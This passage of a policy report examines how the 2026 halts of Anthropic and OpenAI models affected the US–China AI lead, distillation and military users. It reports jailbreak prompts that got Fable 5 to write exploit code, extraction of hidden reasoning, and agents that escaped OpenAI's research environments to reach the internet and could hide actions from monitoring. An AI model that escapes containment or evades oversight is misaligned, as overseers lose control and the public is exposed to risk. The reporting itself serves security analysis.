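Chinese labs have already switched quickly between American models. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, according to Anthropic. After failing with Fable, Zhipu's researchers turned to another American lab's leading model and to Claude Opus 4.6 because they considered those models' safeguards weaker. Anthropic also says that MiniMax secretly runs a service that resells access to American models. The service offers models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, so MiniMax could continue with one company's models if the other's became unavailable.

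Switching still takes work, because a lab has to write new prompts, get around a different company's defences and check that the new answers suit its training data. The replacement may also be a weaker teacher. If the halted lab had the best American model, Chinese labs would have to learn from the second best. Their teacher would then be weaker by the gap between the two models, which is also how far the American frontier would fall back.

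As a rough calculation, suppose distillation always closes half the gap between what a Chinese lab could build alone and the American model it learns from, as IFP's estimate implies it does now. If the best available American model is set back by two months, the Chinese lab is set back by one, so the American lead shrinks by one month instead of two. The constant half is a simplifying assumption and has not been proven.

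An access halt would also hurt the United States sooner than China. It would remove the best American model at once, while finished Chinese models would not get any worse. China's loss would appear only when its labs trained their next models on the outputs of a weaker American model, which may be months later. A halt of a few weeks would therefore cause almost no Chinese loss to offset the American one. In a long training halt, both losses would build up gradually, so China's would come in time to offset part of the American one.

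### How much Chinese labs could do alone

Chinese labs develop many of their own ideas. AI Under Heaven credits them with leading the world in research that makes models more efficient, and gives DeepSeek's Multi-head Latent Attention as an example. This method compresses what a model keeps in memory while it generates text, so the same chip can handle more text. Judging by papers at the leading conference NeurIPS, more than half the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, although that figure includes people who work outside China.

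Despite these strengths, Chinese labs still depend on American ones. ChinaTalk points out that American labs adopt Chinese efficiency methods too, but that American innovations far outnumber Chinese ones. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, has said that Chinese breakthroughs have made models more efficient without developing their underlying principles. He wants Chinese researchers to work on the "intelligence ceiling" instead.

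ByteDance has gone furthest in giving up distillation. In July 2026 its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff not to distil other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven, the Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased him as saying that the practice would "at best, allow us to continually close the gap" and would make it difficult to overtake. The Information, an American outlet, reported a different reason, which was to avoid trouble with the White House. ByteDance had already banned distillation from closed models in 2023, so the July announcement may have changed less than it seemed.

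The ban is at least as good evidence that China needs American models as that it doesn't. Hindustan Times reports that Zhang acknowledged ByteDance was falling behind because it was doing without distillation. ByteDance can tolerate falling behind because it earns money from other businesses, but a start-up that needs a competitive model this year can't wait as easily. A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven that some labs distilled from Claude "just to be fast".

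Losing American models to distill might still make China stronger in the long run. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, warned in 2024 that China would "forever be a follower" if it didn't move from imitation to originality. Researchers at Chinese labs told Hindustan Times that AI systems able to build their own successors may require sophisticated infrastructure that labs relying on distillation won't have. A lab that had to create its own training data and reinforcement-learning systems would start building that infrastructure sooner.

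Chinese labs could stop copying American models if all of them became unavailable for years, but halting one American lab is unlikely to cause this. As long as Chinese labs can still reach Claude or ChatGPT, copying is cheaper for any single lab, even if China as a whole would benefit from more independence. Beijing could push labs away from American models, as it did with Nvidia's H200 chips, but the article in Qiushi suggests that it has no plan to do so.

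### The defences of autumn 2026

American labs have since made copying harder. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports "early evidence" that the company has cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. Claude now summarises its reasoning, and Anthropic separates the underlying text more strictly between conversations and accounts, which should make it harder to recover in a new session. The company has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after a campaign began. Since 24 September it has also charged for some of the requests it blocks.

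OpenAI reports a similar result. In its own tests, testers' success rate at recovering its models' hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%, according to ChinaTalk. Anthropic's measures might cost it 5 to 7% of its revenue, which suggests that it takes the problem seriously.

Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* notes that the figure of 90 to 99% rests on internal evaluations and that Anthropic doesn't know how long the defences will hold. The figure also refers to reasoning data. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes the company as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). Chinese labs can still collect ordinary answers and finished code.

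Hiding a model's reasoning is least effective for programming. According to ChinaTalk, when Claude edits a file or runs a test on a developer's computer, the developer can see each step even if the reasoning stays hidden. A Chinese lab can train on those steps, run the code to check that it works, and then add its own reinforcement learning. Researchers have also trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Student models trained on these reconstructions improved greatly.

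A 90% cut in data also would not necessarily mean a 90% cut in what Chinese labs learn. If the same percentages applied to the 190 million exchanges in the September report, between 1.9 million and 19 million would remain. The upper figure is more than Anthropic reported in February, and the lower is more than twice the number of examples in DeepSeek's experiment. Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation brought significant gains with fewer exchanges than the Chinese campaigns had collected. But an exchange from an ordinary conversation may teach a model much less than one of DeepSeek's chosen examples.

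If the defences hold, Chinese labs will gain less from distilling American models, so halting an American lab will slow them less. But the American lead should also grow. On IFP's figures, ending distillation would eventually bring it close to 13 months. If a halt then set the American frontier back by two months, the lead would shrink by the full two months, to about 11. With distillation at its old level, the same halt would shrink the lead by only one month, from seven to six.

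The effect also depends on how well each lab protects its models. If Anthropic's defences work and a rival's don't, Chinese labs will probably have switched to the rival's models before any halt begins. They would then lose very little if Anthropic stopped, but could lose a good deal more if the rival did.

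## What the 2026 halts of Anthropic and OpenAI models showed

This report has so far calculated what would be lost by halting one lab. In 2026, parts of two labs did stop. The government took two Anthropic models off the market for almost three weeks, OpenAI twice paused some of its own training, and Anthropic delayed training its next model. The government's order and OpenAI's pauses followed the discovery that users, or the models themselves, could get around limits the developer had set.

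### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was available to everyone and had the strongest safeguards Anthropic had applied to any model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity, could use it.

Anthropic received a government letter at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday. The letter ordered it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

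The order rested on export-control law, so foreigners needed a licence from the Commerce Department to use the models. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that, by several accounts, it was the first export control on particular AI models rather than on chips and other hardware. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order an escalation and tells AI developers to consider whether they need to check who their users are.

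The government issued the order after Amazon researchers found prompts that got Fable 5 to point out software weaknesses despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models found the same weaknesses in the company's tests. Every model tested could also write the exploit code, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. If it is correct, the order denied Americans help that anyone could still get from a Chinese model.

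On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a set of American companies and agencies. On 30 June, it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and customers got Fable 5 back the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) puts the lifting of the controls 18 days after the withdrawal.

In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). It had also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon method in over 99% of cases. The new filter flags more harmless programming requests than the old one did, and the older Opus 4.8 answers those instead. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to important new models, which may make its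 later launches take a little longer.

### What the order left running

Every other Claude model stayed on sale, and the order did not cover the training of new ones. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5 by August, Fable 5.1 by September and Opus 5.5 by October. The part of the order most likely to slow Anthropic's research barred its foreign employees from using its two best models. They still had the older ones, so the loss can't have been more than a small part of 18 days' work.

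Customers also lost little capability. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few businesses can have built anything that depended on it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored less than a point below Fable 5 on the ECI, so during the ban ordinary customers could still buy an American model that scored about eight points higher than any Chinese model.

In June, however, officials intervened at both Anthropic and OpenAI, whereas the deletion test assumes that they stop one lab and leave its rivals alone. OpenAI was launching GPT-5.6 in the last week of the month when the government asked it to begin with "a small group of trusted partners". OpenAI complied but warned that such oversight "should not become the long-term default", according to NDTV Profit (2026). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports the same request. For several days, most customers could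 buy neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's newest model.

This did the country little harm, because GPT-5.5 Pro remained available. It would matter far more in a long halt, when the country would rely on the runner-up's next model. Anthropic had predicted something like this on the day of the order. It argued that if the government withdrew models over every narrow flaw in their safeguards, this would "essentially halt all new model deployments" at every leading lab, because no lab knows how to make safeguards perfect.

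Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models under a law with a transparent procedure. It has begun working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a scale for judging flaws in safeguards. One of the four criteria is how much more a flaw lets an attacker do than widely available tools already allow. Going by Anthropic's test results, the Amazon method would score close to zero on this criterion, because Kimi K2.7 could do the same. A regulator using the criterion would be less likely to withdraw an American model while a Chinese one equally useful to an attacker stayed online.

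### Zhipu's good timing

Zhipu launched GLM-5.2 one day after Fable 5 went offline. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, called the American restrictions "deeply regrettable" on X and emphasized his own model's openness, as Shen (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*. Zhipu's shares rallied, which Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute took as a sign that "the market immediately understood the opening that Anthropic just created".

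The order can't have led Zhipu to build GLM-5.2, because the model came out a day later and Epoch AI considers three months a plausible length for a training run. At most, Zhipu could have released a finished model slightly early to take advantage of the news. The rally in its shares is harder to explain, because investors learned of the ban and saw a strong new Chinese model at almost the same time. GLM-5.2 later reached the top of a world ranking for agentic coding, which would probably have pleased shareholders even without the ban.

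NDTV Profit also reports a broader complaint that the shutdown gave valuable time to Chinese developers of open models. Chinese companies did get a chance to sell while a strong competitor was missing from the market. But they got no extra time to build, because their engineers would have had the same 18 days anyway and Anthropic's engineers kept working throughout.

### Whether customers left, and came back

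OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers pay by the token to use competing models, publishes figures on which models they use. By late August, Chinese models accounted for more than 60% of its traffic and American models for about 30%, down from roughly 70% a year earlier, according to Fortune (2026). Chinese models' share of usage by American firms was about 60% in July, up from less than 10% a year before, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026).

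This shift began before the ban and continued after it. In *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, the investment researcher Asplund (2026) dates the Chinese rise from March, three months before the order. Fortune attributes the rise to price and performance.

The figures after the ban are less conclusive. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, and seven weeks later the Chinese share was as high as ever. This could mean that customers who left in June liked the alternatives and didn't return, or that few of them had left because of the ban. Anthropic's share of OpenRouter traffic shrank in June while Zhipu's grew, but total traffic was also growing, so a smaller share doesn't necessarily mean Claude received fewer requests.

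Fortune's August ranking suggests that the ban was a minor cause of the shift. Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 ranks first, followed by models from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Alibaba and Moonshot. If the ban had driven the shift, Zhipu would probably be near the top, because its launch was well timed to attract customers cut off from Anthropic's models, but it isn't in the top five.

The July figures probably do not show customers returning just after Fable 5 came back. eWeek cites a GuruFocus estimate that the Chinese share among American firms was 63% in the first week of July, and Fortune gives 58% for the middle of the month. But Fortune calls 58% a record, so the two figures must come from different counts.

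Anthropic's terms also made returning less attractive to customers who had switched to a cheap model during the ban. Until 7 July, most subscribers could use Fable 5 for only half of their weekly allowance, and after that they had to pay for it separately.

OpenRouter's figures cover only part of the market. They leave out customers who buy Fable 5 through Anthropic's own apps or through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as well as companies that run open models themselves. El Financiero lists Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase among the American firms that have adopted Chinese models on local servers, and such firms may pay the Chinese developers nothing.

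Token counts also overstate how much money goes to cheap models. According to Asplund, OpenRouter's income per token fell by about 60% as cheaper tokens spread. Developers often send bulk work to a cheap model and keep an expensive one for the hard parts, so the cheap model can account for most of the tokens but a much smaller share of the spending.

There is no sign that the remaining American labs raised prices later in the year, as they could have if losing Fable 5 had left buyers short of good models. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a fifth less than its predecessor. The price of OpenAI's flagship fell by the same fraction. Chinese models are still much cheaper, as they were before the ban. Alibaba's new Qwen4-Max costs $4.50 per million output tokens, about a ninth as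 much as either American model.

### Customers abroad

Shen reports that the suspension led developers and businesses around the world to reconsider their dependence on American technology. The order gave them more reason to do so than a technical fault at one company would have, because it applied to all foreign nationals, including citizens of allied countries. American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, but at the end of the month Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to its Glasswing partners abroad.

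This weakens the argument that a halted lab's foreign customers would mostly move to its American rivals. A company in Tokyo that fears another such order would still be at risk if it moved from Anthropic to OpenAI, because the US government could issue the same order to OpenAI and had already held back GPT-5.6. Running an open-weight model on its own servers would protect it, and most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. So an access halt based on nationality may push foreign customers towards China even if it hardly changes which country has the better models.

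A training halt gives users much less reason to worry about losing access to a model. When OpenAI paused part of its training in August, ChatGPT users had no new reason to think they would lose it.

It is hard to say how much the June order damaged trust. Shen wrote on 23 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, and could report only what businesses were considering. Eighteen days is hardly long enough for a large company to choose a new supplier, let alone switch to it. The lasting effect is more likely to be in later contracts, as buyers might insist on a second supplier or keep an open-weight model in reserve. That would give Chinese labs a foothold without showing up in Anthropic's sales that summer.

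### The model gap before and after June

The measured gap between US and Chinese AI models shrank during the month of the ban. Chinese models trailed by 9% in May and a record-low 6% in June, according to Bloomberg Intelligence calculations reported in ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The gap had averaged 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months.

Bloomberg Intelligence credits GLM-5.2, which Zhipu had finished before the order. The gap was also below its average in May, before any model was withdrawn, and it had fallen to 3% by October, months after Fable 5 returned. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which confirmed that Zhipu's success was not a fluke, came out 34 days after the order, too soon for Moonshot to have started training it in response.

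Anthropic released four major models in the five months after the order. This is evidence against damage to American capability, which should have made the company's later models late or disappointing. On the estimates given earlier, the US lead fell to about five months with the release of Kimi K3 and returned to about seven by the end of the year. Chinese and American releases can explain both changes without any effect from the order.

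### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's first pause followed the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says it immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters on certain tasks, including those that let them execute code. It then suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Meanwhile, it strengthened its research environments, had testers attack them and expanded its monitoring, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

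Much of OpenAI's work continued. The pause was already over when OpenAI announced it on 18 August, and smaller training runs and evaluations were under way, Fortune (2026) reported that day. Only the largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold, because OpenAI first wanted more evidence from smaller runs that its models behaved as intended. It restarted the large run on 28 August.

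Six days later, OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, which took first place on the ECI. Epoch AI first scored it at 166, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 164, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Fable 5.1 still scored three points higher on software engineering.

The two-week pause may have set OpenAI back in ways that Astra's score doesn't show. OpenAI can't have trained Astra in six days, so the score is almost no evidence about the run that had to wait. The pause may also have delayed Astra's release, but outsiders don't know when OpenAI had meant to launch it. OpenAI says that its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gives no figure, and a company under investigation for a security failure has reason to stress how much it is giving up.

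The run that restarted on 28 August would have shaped a later model. The first could be GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released 81 days after the restart, but the company has not publicly confirmed a connection.

The September pause was shorter and covered more. OpenAI suspended both training and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. They succeeded by finding previously unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the internet.

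The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one flaw was in Brotli, a data-compression tool used by much web software. OpenAI says that before resuming training, it fixed the flaws the agents had found. In a separate review, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes. Even so, the halt led to some real repairs, with the loss of 11 days of training.

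OpenAI also reportedly shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Customers therefore waited 75 days for the next flagship, from the release of Astra on 3 September to that of GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. They had a good substitute in GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored only one point below Astra on the ECI in October, at a fifth of the price.

### Who led through early December

Three weeks after it resumed training, OpenAI was tied with Anthropic for first place on the ECI. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 both scored 169 as of 23 October. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 168, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Fable 5.1 scored 166.

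Repeating the deletion test on these scores gives a better result for the United States than in the summer. Removing either OpenAI or Anthropic leaves the top American score at 169. Removing both lowers it to Google's 166, a loss of about two and a half months, compared with more than six in June. Google had improved quickly since early September, when its best new model scored only 157. There is no evidence that it gained from OpenAI's troubles, and it must have begun work on Argon before the September pause.

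All three labs released new flagship models within ten days in November. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra then topped the ECI (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Fable 5.2 also took first place from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis index (PYMNTS, *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*). The best Chinese model on that index was 18 points behind.

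Users' preferences support the same conclusion. Arena ranks models by users' votes between anonymous answers. In the week to 22 November, Gemini 4 Carbon came first, Meta's Muse Wonder fourth and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3, 22nd. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) warns that these votes measure taste, not capability. Chinese models did better at designing web pages, where Qwen4-Max came ninth.

In *AI #197*, Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in early December that OpenAI's new flagship was intelligent but had become less useful in many ways, and he kept using Opus 5.5 for most things. One reviewer's impression is not enough to show that the pauses harmed the model, and labs also release awkward models without any pause. Still, a pause in reinforcement learning could have had this effect, because that stage teaches a model to carry out tasks.

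### Too short to measure

Any delay from these halts would have been too small to measure with the ECI, even if each day of a halt had set progress back a full day. The last column of the table shows how much the frontier would normally advance in the time each halt lasted.

| Halt | What stopped | What carried on | Length | Usual ECI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Access to two models | Other Claude models, training | 18 days | 0.7 points |
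| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning for coming releases | Products, much other research | 2 weeks (longer for the largest run) | 0.6 points |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of the most capable models | Services to customers | 11 days | 0.4 points |
| Anthropic, late 2026 | Start of the next model's training | Products, smaller experiments | 6 weeks | 1.7 points |

All four figures are well below the three-point margin of error for a single score. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-6 Astra rose from 166 to 169 between September and late October, though the model had not changed. That revision is five times the most OpenAI could have lost in its two-week pause.

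OpenAI paused twice and reportedly shelved a flagship model, and Anthropic went without its best model for 18 days, yet by early December the best Chinese model was still months behind both labs. The absence of a visible loss is weak evidence that short pauses do no harm, but much better evidence against the claim that stopping a leading American lab for a few weeks gives China the lead.

The companies' own pauses probably also understate how much a compulsory pause would set a lab back. OpenAI could choose what to stop, and it had Astra nearly ready to sell. It kept the smaller runs going, so its researchers still had work and it could tell when the large run was safe to restart. A regulator might order a halt midway through a run, at a lab with no new model close to release, and not let the lab choose what to stop.

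Anthropic's six-week delay is the longest of the training halts and should be the most informative, but the affected model probably won't be out before the spring of 2027. Even then, the expected loss is too small to detect with the ECI.

A halt of several months would differ from the 2026 halts in more than length. In each of those, staff and customers had good reason to expect that work would soon resume, and the labs had recent or nearly finished models to sell in the meantime. After nine months without training, OpenAI would have had no Astra ready to release, and its newest model would have been older than those of several rivals.

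## Military and cyber-defence users who depend on one lab

A halt that barely changes ECI scores can still hurt particular government users. A business that loses Claude can often switch to ChatGPT the same day, but a military analyst who handles secret material can use only software approved for classified networks. Replacing a model on those networks means testing the new one, certifying the system around it and rebuilding whatever staff had built on the old one. If the lost model had a skill that no other approved model has, the analyst may have no replacement.

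The US government faced both problems in 2026, each time because its own orders cut off its users. In February it told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. In June its export order cut off access to Mythos 5 for parts of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects government networks.

### How the Pentagon came to rely on Claude

Until the last week of February 2026, the Defense Department had only one AI supplier for its classified networks. Anthropic's Claude was the first model approved for them, and xAI's became the second that week, Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reports. The department had awarded contracts of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, according to Task & Purpose's *The Pentagon is throwing $200 million at ‘Grok for Government’*.

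Staff had built a lot on Claude. The software company Palantir runs the Maven Smart System, which organises intelligence for the armed forces. Officials fed satellite images and drone footage from Maven into Claude and other models to identify possible targets. Some of Maven's prompts and automated workflows were built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026).

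The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused two of them, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using the company's technology, though Fortune (2026) quotes him as allowing a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the department. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk the same day and signed the formal determination on 3 March. Officials normally reserve that label for companies tied to foreign adversaries.

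The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, so the department had to replace its main classified AI model while using it in a war.

### Seven months to replace one supplier

Forecasts of how long it would take to replace Anthropic's tools differed widely. People familiar with the dispute expected the military to need three months or more to regain an equally powerful tool on its classified networks, according to *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools*. Joe Saunders, head of the government contractor RunSafe Security, said that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, expected little trouble because the Pentagon was already bringing in other models, according to MeriTalk's *DOD CTO Predicts Minimal Disruption in Anthropic Exit*.

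The deadline slipped twice, from 27 August to 2 September and then to 29 September. By 10 September, Michael said, about 90% of the classified work had moved, and Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October, a little over seven months after Trump's order, an official told the BBC that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*).

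Several of the BBC's sources said that the department had still been using Claude the week before, for intelligence work and in operations against Iran. This would be consistent with Michael's account if the most recent uses were outside Maven, but several of the sources said that the intelligence work included work done through Maven. The seven-month figure is safer to rely on than Michael's "months ago".

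Not all of that time went on technical work. The Air Force didn't issue its own one-page order until 21 May, nearly three months after the ban, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). Some staff deliberately delayed complying, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same, expecting a settlement. Contractors often couldn't easily tell whether software they had bought from other companies relied on Claude. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* says that replacing one model with another on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer.

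In the first weeks, some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel. Developers faced losing the agents they had built to sift data, and one contractor complained that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. By September, Michael was saying that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. He had led the department's side in the dispute, and his critics had spent months building on Claude, so neither side was neutral. No one has published a measurement of how much the work suffered.

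OpenAI, Google and xAI took over. The BBC's sources said OpenAI's tools spread furthest in some military departments. On 31 August, ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal for everyday work (Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

Rivals did fill the gap, as the general test of substitution predicts, but Claude remained in use while they did. In mid-March, the department's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month even to begin moving off the Anthropic products in use in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). If Anthropic's services had stopped on 28 February, classified users would have had Grok, which had been approved days earlier, and Maven would have needed rebuilding during a war. A training halt at Anthropic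 on the same day would not have affected them for months.

### Two courts and one supplier

The department had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and the courts split. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views. The *Anthropic v. DOW summary judgment order* (2026) notes that officials were still discussing the use of Anthropic's Mythos model in sensitive work, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

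On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). For now, the department can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. The ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

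The D.C. Circuit majority did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but it held that a supplier can be a risk simply because it might stop a product from doing something the military needs. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, the ruling could extend to other American companies whose restrictions conflict with government requirements.

A lab that withdraws a model for safety reasons would create much the same problem for a department that depends on it. The ruling doesn't deal with that case, but a lab with defence customers now has one more reason to hesitate before withdrawing a model. On a related point, seventeen former national security officials supporting Anthropic argued that companies will be reluctant to build in safeguards if any safeguard the department dislikes can lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National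 Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

### What the NSA lost in June

Mythos was harder to replace than ordinary Claude because of its skill at finding and fixing weaknesses in software. Even Michael treated it differently, calling it "a separate national security moment" for the whole government to handle in May, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost of a news report on his television interviews. The Pentagon had officially called Anthropic a danger, but one of the BBC's sources said that employees there used the company's tools, including Mythos, throughout the dispute.

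Outside the department, organisations mostly got access to Mythos through Project Glasswing. By June, the programme had grown to roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including operators of critical infrastructure. They used Mythos to search for flaws before attackers could find them. The export order of 12 June cut them off from Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration across the cyber and tech industries.

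Some analysts at the NSA, a Defense Department agency, learned on a Friday in June that they would lose Mythos 5, according to two unnamed people cited in Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). One of the two said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under existing arrangements. The agency's red teams, who attack their own side's networks to find weak points, reportedly lost Mythos altogether because their authority to use it came through Glasswing. That detail is third-hand, since a US official gave it to The Economist's defence editor, who posted it on X.

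Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. According to the same official, Warner had misunderstood an authorised red-team exercise, and Mythos had not breached the NSA. The exercise suggests why the agency would miss Mythos if it lost access, though nobody has published what the red teams found.

If the NSA was among the American agencies that regained Mythos 5 on 26 June, it lost access for at most two weeks. An interruption that short does harm only if an attacker uses a flaw that defenders would otherwise have fixed in time, and no public report links an attack to the interruption.

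It is unclear whether another lab could have supplied a substitute. OpenAI's best model was less than a point behind Fable 5 on the ECI, but the ECI measures general ability, and Mythos mattered for one skill. Even if a substitute had been equally good, the NSA would have needed permission to run it on its own networks before the red teams could use it, and nothing in the Pentagon's experience suggests that the NSA could have got this within two weeks.

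### Chinese forces and ordinary models

China's armed forces can get AI models more simply, because most leading Chinese labs publish theirs. In October 2025, Reuters reported seeing a dozen Chinese military tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. The state-owned arms maker Norinco had shown off a self-driving military vehicle that used DeepSeek's model. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours. A year earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers with links to the Chinese army had built an intelligence tool on Meta's Llama model, although Meta's terms forbade military use.

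Tenders and researchers' accounts of their own systems are evidence of interest more than of use. A tender shows what an army wants to buy, and researchers tend to describe their own work favourably. The Jamestown Foundation found Chinese papers on distillation for military use, but these have the same limitation. None of this evidence shows how many Chinese units rely on these models, or what they use them for.

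Open weights give the Chinese army one clear advantage, because no supplier can switch off a model the army already has or change the terms. If DeepSeek closed tomorrow, the army would lose only future versions. The drawback is that its models are about seven months behind the American ones.

For much military work, seven months may matter less than how people can use the model. One American official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with a paid Claude account at home. The GenAI.mil portal didn't let the official build agents, connect a model to an inbox or call one from other software. The twelvefold difference can't come mainly from the quality of the models, because the portal offered versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok. This is one person's estimate, and that person evidently likes Claude. Still, an army that builds a slightly old model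 into its daily work could easily get more from it than a rival whose staff can only chat with the newest one.

In offensive hacking, better integration can't help if the model is unable to write the attack. Kimi K3 never took full control of the browser in the British and American tests, while the strongest American models often did. The American military would therefore lose more from going without Mythos than from using the previous model version in the software that drafts its briefings.

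### Lowering the cost

An order can exempt named users. When the department began removing Claude, its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, allowed exceptions for mission-critical activities with "no viable alternative". CBS News reports that only she could grant one, and that the unit asking had to submit a plan for limiting the risk. The June order had no exception that worked in practice, so it shut out Americans along with the foreigners it was aimed at. The NSA employs only US citizens, and the government knows who they are. A list of approved agencies, like the one the government accepted two weeks later, could have kept them connected from the start. An exemption makes less sense if the model itself is dangerous, for instance because it has escaped from its tests, although such a model is safer on a closed network than on the open internet.

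Leaving older models running takes even less work, because they are already certified and staff have already built on them. If the NSA did keep its earlier versions of Mythos, most of its work could probably continue through a short ban on Mythos 5. This won't help if the older models have the same fault, and it becomes less useful as attackers improve. In late June, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States and four other English-speaking countries, warned that frontier AI could change the threat from cyberattacks within months.

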